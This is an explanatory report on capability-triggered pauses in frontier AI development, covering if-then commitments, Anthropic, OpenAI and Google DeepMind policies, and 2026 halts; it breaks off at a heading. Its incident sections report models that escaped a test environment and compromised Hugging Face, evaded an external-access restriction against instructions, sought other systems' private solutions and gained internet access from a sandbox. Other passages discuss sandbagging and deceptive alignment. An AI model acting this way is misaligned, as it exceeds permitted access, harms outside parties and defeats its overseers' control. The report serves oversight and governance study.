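# Capability-Triggered Pauses in AI Development as a Safeguard Against Undetected Misalignment

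## What is a capability-triggered pause?

A capability-triggered pause is a halt to the training, internal use or release of an AI model that begins when the model reaches a set level of ability. Nobody needs to have found a fault in the model first. AI companies began to publish promises of this kind in September 2023, as parts of longer policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

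Such promises are usually if-then commitments: if a model has ability X, the developer must delay its work until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who credits the term to another paper, worked through one in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's example is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert adviser can help a novice past the steps where novices usually fail, and the fear is that a model could do the same for anyone with access to it. The commitment takes effect at a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". A model reaches this threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000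 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

Someone then has to test whether a given model has reached the threshold. The ideal test would give such people the model and some basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and count the successes in each group. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve producing and releasing weapons. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Question sets cost little, and most testing in 2024 relied on simple tests like these. A model that fails easy questions would probably fail as an adviser too, but a model that passes them may or may not be dangerous.

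The trigger is the observation that starts the pause. It can be a test result, an incident or an amount of computing. Developers who use computing as the trigger may measure effective compute, which adjusts training computation for better algorithms so that models from different years can be compared. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer between the trigger and the threshold, so that safeguards are required when tests suggest that the model is close to having the capability.

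The example calls for two safeguards. The developer must offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model. Taken literally, this also affects training, since a company that may not keep a model has little reason to finish making it. Karnofsky therefore expects a pause in development once there are warning signs.

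Under the resume condition, work may continue when the safeguards exist. Companies have since added more documentation requirements to this condition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that company policies commonly require an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

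A model can also cross a threshold without triggering a pause. If the safeguards are ready, the developer applies them and continues. It pauses only if they are not ready. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that they released those models with additional safeguards.

Anthropic (2023) described the possible cases in more detail in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. If a test result reached the alarm level and the security measures were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the alarm proved too sensitive, staff would write new tests, revise the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level of risk, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put the matching security in place. If the model had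 already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and convene senior executives to decide whether to delete them. The procedure does not require anyone to show that the model has bad aims, so a company could properly halt work on a model with nothing wrong with it.

### What stops and what keeps running

The word "pause" hides an important choice, because a developer can stop public release, internal use or training, and each leaves different work running.

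Stopping public release is the mildest option. Customers keep the older models, while staff inside the company continue to use the new model and train its successor. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that AI agents in internal use could try to sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company's computers or recruit human supporters, and that testing models just before release does nothing to catch these attempts during internal use.

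Apollo Research (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. Halting internal deployment takes the new model away from the company's own engineers, but earlier models stay in service, and the company may still be training others. Internal use can overlap with training and safety testing. Anthropic's first policy counted as internal usage both red-teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using scores for its outputs. A complete ban on internal use would therefore stop some training and lock out the people who study the model for dangers. Outside assessors need access too. Four companies each had to give METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot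 study of misalignment risk from AI agents inside those companies.

When a company stops training a stronger model, its existing models keep running, both internally and for customers. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan for such a pause, its partners would keep their current models while its staff built the missing security measures. The half-trained model's weights would remain in storage, where a thief could still take them. A company that stopped its large training run but kept improving the tools around its models would also still be making those models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses "scaling" broadly enough to cover better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material).

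The appropriate halt depends on which safeguard is missing. In METR's bioweapons example, a developer that cannot stop users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with bioweapons must not deploy it, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the model's weights from theft must secure them as well as it can and not build more models with that ability until its security improves.

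### Why ability is the trigger

Ordinary correction begins when someone finds a fault. For example, a customer reports a harmful answer, or a red-teamer finds a wording that gets around the model's refusals, and engineers trace the problem and patch it. Anthropic's 2023 policy also included this procedure, with a promise to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities promptly. A capability-triggered pause can begin before anyone finds a fault, so it will sometimes stop work unnecessarily.

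A model is misaligned when it has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass a set of checks might learn to rewrite the checks. Engineers can correct this if somebody notices. Misalignment is undetected when no test, monitor or person has found it. It need not involve deception, since a model might behave well in every situation its testers tried and badly in one that none of them imagined. Deceptive alignment is more worrying. METR describes it as a model appearing to share its developers' objectives under monitoring while secretly pursuing conflicting ones.

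A model's aims are harder to measure than its abilities. One clear success at a task shows that a model can do it, provided the model has not simply memorised the answer. But good behaviour in a test is consistent with many different aims, so it does not show what the model would do in all the other situations it may meet, including those in which nobody is watching. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made much the same distinction in the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), saying that developers could already run concrete tests of capability but not yet of safety.

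The harm a flaw can cause also depends on how capable the model is. A model with bad aims but little skill can do only limited damage, even if those aims go undetected. By pausing at a given capability level, a developer tries to cap the harm from both known and undetected flaws.

"Measurable" needs some qualification, because a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after better prompting, with more tools or after further training. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. A model might also deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. Anthropic already warned in its first policy that a misaligned model of a later generation could conceal its capabilities under certain testing regimes. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected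 before deployment. Ability is easier to measure than aims, but a model's aims can affect how much ability it shows in a test.

### Two claims for the pause

One claim that makes this kind of pause attractive as a defence against misalignment is that it needs no cooperation from the AI. People pause their own work, as when engineers end a training job, administrators withdraw access or executives call off a launch.

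Cooperation can mean two things here: non-resistance and active support. Non-resistance means that an AI doesn't interfere when people stop, change or replace it. For example, it doesn't try to copy its weights elsewhere when engineers shut down its training run. Active support means that the AI helps its overseers, for example by honestly doing its best on a test of weapons knowledge. A pause requires less cooperation from the model than a scheme that relies on the model to report its own faults. Whether a pause requires any cooperation depends partly on the trigger, since the model's effort affects a test score but not a count of training computation.

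The other claim is that the pause protects against flaws nobody has found. Since the trigger depends only on ability, an undetected flaw does not prevent the pause unless it leads the model to hide what it can do. For the pause to protect against the flaw, the tests have to cover the abilities through which it would do harm. One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that tests for every known problem would still miss problems nobody has thought of. Developers also have to remove the flaw or add a safeguard that would contain it before work resumes, or the pause only postpones the harm.

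### Where the idea came from

Much of the early writing on capability-triggered pauses appeared within about a week in September 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September and committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic credited the framework to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, now called METR, which published its own explanation of the framework on 26 September.

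The day before, a pseudonymous author had posted "Aim for conditional pauses" in the *AI pause debate*, a series on the EA Forum, which is an online forum of the effective altruism movement. Earlier that year, an open letter had asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The post argued instead for a pause that would begin only when tests showed a dangerous level of ability. The author expected that safety researchers would then have stronger models to study, and that more people would support a rule that didn't stop anything they were already doing. The author conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, and took seriously the worry that less cautious developers would use any pause to catch up. Hubinger's post urged campaigners who had a condition for resuming in mind to get companies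 to write it into their policies. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined how several companies could all pause if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous model.

Karnofsky helped develop these ideas in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment paper presented them a year later as a possible compromise. People who expected dangerous abilities soon would get safeguards soon, while people who expected them late or never would agree to little beyond the cost of testing. The paper left open where the thresholds should lie. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published that December, proposed six thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (advising a non-expert, and strengthening a state's weapons programme) and two concern cyberattacks (strengthening a state's operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery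 or exploitation of unknown software vulnerabilities). The other two are far cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research itself.

An ability made the list only if it carried a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. It also had to be specific enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. Karnofsky deals with misalignment in the safeguards, not in the six thresholds. One safeguard is "assurance against rogue AI", a strong plan for avoiding, countering or detecting models that seek power against their developers' wishes. Karnofsky added that the science behind such plans was young, and that it was not clear how or when anyone could carry them out reliably.

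## What do developers' policies promise to stop, and at what point?

Karnofsky's six thresholds were proposals and did not bind any company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written their own thresholds, and their policies differ most in what the company must do once a model reaches one. OpenAI's policy most plainly requires a halt to development. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general duty to pause, but it now promises to delay only in two competitive situations. Google DeepMind mostly ties its thresholds to reviews before release.

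### Anthropic's general duty to pause, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause when scaling outran its safeguards, and that commitment survived several revisions. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models until safeguards had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. One purpose of such a promise was to speed up work on safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023 calls it a forcing function, because a company that may not train a model with a given ability until certain protections exist has a strong reason to build them in time.

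The revisions kept the duty but changed the thresholds and safeguards it depended on. The changelog to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these changes. The change most relevant to misalignment came with version 2.0 in October 2024. The first policy automatically required a higher standard of safeguards for a model that reached the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. Version 2.0 replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, staff evaluate it further and speed up their work on stronger safeguards, but the higher standard no longer applies automatically.

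Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of security measures and limits on use. That may well be right about the risk, but the threshold that most directly described an AI operating outside human control lost its automatic consequence.

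Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two, one for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research and one for models that can dramatically speed up progress. Two months later it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) than through theft. The narrower standard also makes a pause less likely, because Anthropic had to pause only while the required safeguards were missing.

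### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic gave up the general duty in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that the danger from AI depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) preferred honesty about such constraints to promises that nobody would keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

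The new policy separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations. The plans are measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The recommendations describe what every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, applies this split to four thresholds.

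| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument to a higher standard, covering well-resourced attackers |
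| People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access and enough skill to carry out sabotage with catastrophic later effects | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and reports with outside review | Strong arguments that outside users, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

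None of the plans in the middle column includes a halt. The columns differ on new weapons, for example. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to make theft by well-resourced attackers unlikely, but it promises only to match or exceed its existing ASL-3 protections, not to wait until it has the stronger security.

The sabotage threshold is the one most closely related to misalignment. It depends on how capable the systems are, how much people rely on them, and what they can reach, so a company could stay below it by restricting access to a very capable model.

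### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which covers commitments that depend on competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but not automate AI research would therefore trigger neither promise.

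In version 3.0, the working definition of this threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Progress must run, or look set to run, at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate so far, with large contributions from AI excluded from both baselines. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

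Doubling the rate of progress is demanding because the gains multiply. Suppose that a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a single year would have to bring two normal years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A company could thus automate much of its research without crossing the threshold by this route, if other sources of progress were shrinking at the same time.

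The first row of Appendix A, "Anthropic in the lead", applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends, even without such an argument, if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

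The second row covers the case where Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that their risks are contained. Anthropic must then reduce overall risk at least as much as these competitors do, as far as it can judge, and delay development and deployment until it does.

Under the third row, "General upleveling", Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. This row does not require delay. It also doesn't depend on a highly capable model, so it can apply well before the other two.

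Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all cross the research threshold in the same month. If both rivals can show that their risks are contained, Anthropic must match them or wait. If one of them can't, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor a field of careful competitors, so neither promise of delay applies. Anthropic was worried about this situation when it rewrote the policy. In April 2026, it added that it may pause in other cases too. The policy now says that it would "strongly consider" doing so to improve the safety of its models, but doesn't require a pause in those cases.

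Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the decision. The two officials also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it needs no outside permission. It issued five versions between February and July 2026 and changed the definition of the research threshold twice in that time.

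### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

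In biology, for instance, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

Under its policy, OpenAI may not release a High model to customers until it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Development can continue in the meantime, under strict security. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

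The difference exists because a Critical model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. In cybersecurity, the Critical level covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI includes its own infrastructure among the possible targets. In self-improvement, the Critical level covers a superhuman AI researcher. It also covers a model that produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI warns that new abilities and risks could then appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them. Holding back the release would not help with either danger, so OpenAI wants its approach to Critical models to withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models as well as malicious customers.

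OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development only at the Critical level, but it also requires some safeguards at the High level before a model is released. OpenAI must protect High models against theft while it develops them, and a model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI left some doubt about when that halt ends. Taken literally, its framework only requires the company to write a Critical standard before the halt ends. Elsewhere, the framework more strictly requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

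The clause's first real case came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements but continued other work on the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the threshold as worded in 2025, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). In practice, OpenAI treated the clause as a condition that each piece of work had to meet, which is much weaker than stopping all development of the model.

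OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives some idea of the direction. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such a rule would apply even if no one had found that the model had reached a dangerous level. On that date OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

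OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, but while Anthropic's adds a duty to delay in certain competitive situations, OpenAI's says it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that under this clause OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

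At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model may proceed can also approve a change to the rule, though the board can reverse that approval.

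### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. A more exploratory set covers a model's ability to undermine human control. Staff run early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

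In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off an alert before the protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests. It could therefore choose to continue without pausing. In the 2025 version, the main control is a review of the safety case before an external launch, once a model has reached a relevant level. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment for the levels that concern machine learning research. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company can revise the framework.

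### How an outside assessment graded the promises

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, using 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores were low, from 8 to 35 percent. One criterion was whether a company had a policy of pausing development when its safeguards fell short of the required standard, until they met it. On this criterion, the highest score was 50 percent, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less.

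These scores are consistent with METR's finding that eight of twelve policies had conditions for halting development. METR checked only whether a policy had such a condition, while SaferAI graded how good it was. A policy with only a vague sentence about possibly pausing would count in METR's total and still get a low grade from SaferAI.

SaferAI's assessment of Anthropic is out of date. At the time, Anthropic's policy was version 2.2, which included a general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that promise two months later, so the old score on halting development is probably too high for the current policy. The assessment of OpenAI is less dated, because OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its policy when it released Astra in September 2026, but it will need to be redone once the promised revision appears.

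### Which clauses depend on ability alone

Most of the clauses above require someone to judge more than a model's ability.

| Clause | What stops | What people must judge besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical level, with no Critical standard yet specified | Further development | Nothing else |
| OpenAI: Critical level, with a standard specified | Development that lacks sufficient safeguards | Whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
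| OpenAI: High level | Release, and for cybersecurity also large-scale internal use | Whether the safeguards are sufficient, which may include how the model behaves |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Development and deployment, as needed | Whether rivals are far behind, and whether there is a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Development and deployment, as needed | How good the rivals' protections are, and whether Anthropic's match them |
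| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | External launch, and large-scale internal use for research levels | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Developers judge a model's behaviour mostly when assessing its safeguards. OpenAI lists several claims that could show that a High model is protected against its own misalignment. Two are about its behaviour: that it applies human values in new situations, and that it reliably follows instructions. The others are that it can't carry out tasks on its own, that people and monitoring systems would catch harmful actions, and that it lacks the access to do damage. OpenAI can therefore sometimes satisfy the clause without determining the model's aims. Anthropic's recommended argument against sabotage is similar. It may at first rest on what the models can't do, but as they become more capable it will probably also need evidence that they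 are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

Only OpenAI's Critical clause is triggered by a finding about a model's abilities alone, and only until the company has written a standard for Critical safeguards. That finding is partly a matter of judgement, since OpenAI's advisory group weighs test results alongside other evidence before deciding that a model has reached the Critical level.

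## When have developers actually stopped, and what made them?

OpenAI has applied its Critical clause once, when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed other work that year, usually because a model had done something nobody had authorised. To compare these stops, a reader needs to know what triggered each one, what the developer halted, what kept running, how long the halt lasted and what ended it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, which often leave out dates.

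### A long-running model withdrawn from staff

OpenAI temporarily withdrew an internal model from the limited number of staff who were using it under monitoring. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company withdrew it.

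Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one experiment, staff told it to post its results only in an internal chat channel. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to publish them on an outside website, and got past a restriction on external access to do so. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

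OpenAI paused all internal use of this model but did not mention pausing anything else. Few people had access to the model, so the pause was small for the company. OpenAI did not give dates for the pause, but by 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low severity. This is reasonable evidence that the company had dealt with the failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about other failures, because the replays covered only situations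 that had already gone wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were being tested on their ability to attack software. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI responded with several halts of different lengths. It immediately paused all use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case whether the remaining work could safely resume. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes first.

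OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them with attacks and extend the monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company did not say when that hold began, but it lasted at least ten days, because OpenAI had announced it on 18 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

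The research environment seems to have been the weak point. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

OpenAI has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a standing policy for small pauses triggered by a model's behaviour.

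OpenAI has given two slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. On 18 August it attributed its general slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra's abilities. On 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The dates favour the second explanation. OpenAI described the pause as over on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, and OpenAI did not decide until the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The longer hold on larger runs for future versions of Astra is harder to assign to one cause, because by then OpenAI was worried about both the incident and the model.

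### Astra

The Astra restrictions are the clearest example of a capability-triggered pause so far. OpenAI imposed them on 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level. The trigger was therefore uncertainty about whether the model had reached the threshold, much like the buffer that Karnofsky recommended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

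Astra work could continue only if it met security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also monitored everything Astra did as an agent. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the halt disrupted safety research less.

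The evidence of Astra's ability grew stronger over the following weeks. The model scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts set it to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. These results led OpenAI to confirm the Critical level on 1 September.

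OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on better results in safety tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. The usual protections were switched off or only observing during these tests, so the results describe the models' tendencies, not what would happen in normal use.

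OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restrictions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Part of the work had stopped when Astra was suspected of being Critical, but the large training run restarted four days before this was confirmed. The confirmation came two days before release and stopped nothing further, although crossing a threshold might be expected to halt work.

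### A threshold that halted nothing

Anthropic had a similar finding fifteen months earlier. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established whether the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

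The trigger was again uncertainty about the model's abilities, but Anthropic did not halt anything. It added classifiers, programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content, and made the model's weights harder to steal. It released the model the same day. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, stayed under the older protections.

OpenAI has also passed thresholds without stopping. It strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. These cases differ from Astra mainly in how much of the protection was ready at the time of the finding.

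### The September pause

On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, "OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again", 2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than its earlier ones.

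The halt was nonetheless very broad. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest generation of models, along with any other internal use of them that involved tools. Unlike its restrictions on Astra, the pause covered more than one model and made no exception for work that met a certain standard. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, because the pause applied only to internal research and development.

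News reports gave two different causes. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, likewise placed it after OpenAI disclosed that agents had entered such sites without authorisation. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's incident report connects the pause to the separate event of 20 September, which settles the question. TechSpot also reported that a kill switch had failed, so stopping took more than someone giving an order.

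OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI did not restart the run in which the incident occurred. 北京商报 reported that it would begin a new one with more alignment training, although the old run had already penalised escapes of this kind. That detail is discouraging because it suggests that a model can keep doing something its developers know about and are training it not to do.

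The incident also came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its large run under the stricter requirements. The monitoring apparently worked well, since the alert arrived sooner than the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. But a model still found a gap in the isolation of one of the environments, even though OpenAI had improved its controls enough to meet its own condition for resuming.

During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, which had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), but Beaumont, whose report quotes Jain, called it a delay. OpenAI did not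 say when the delay would end.

### What Anthropic delayed

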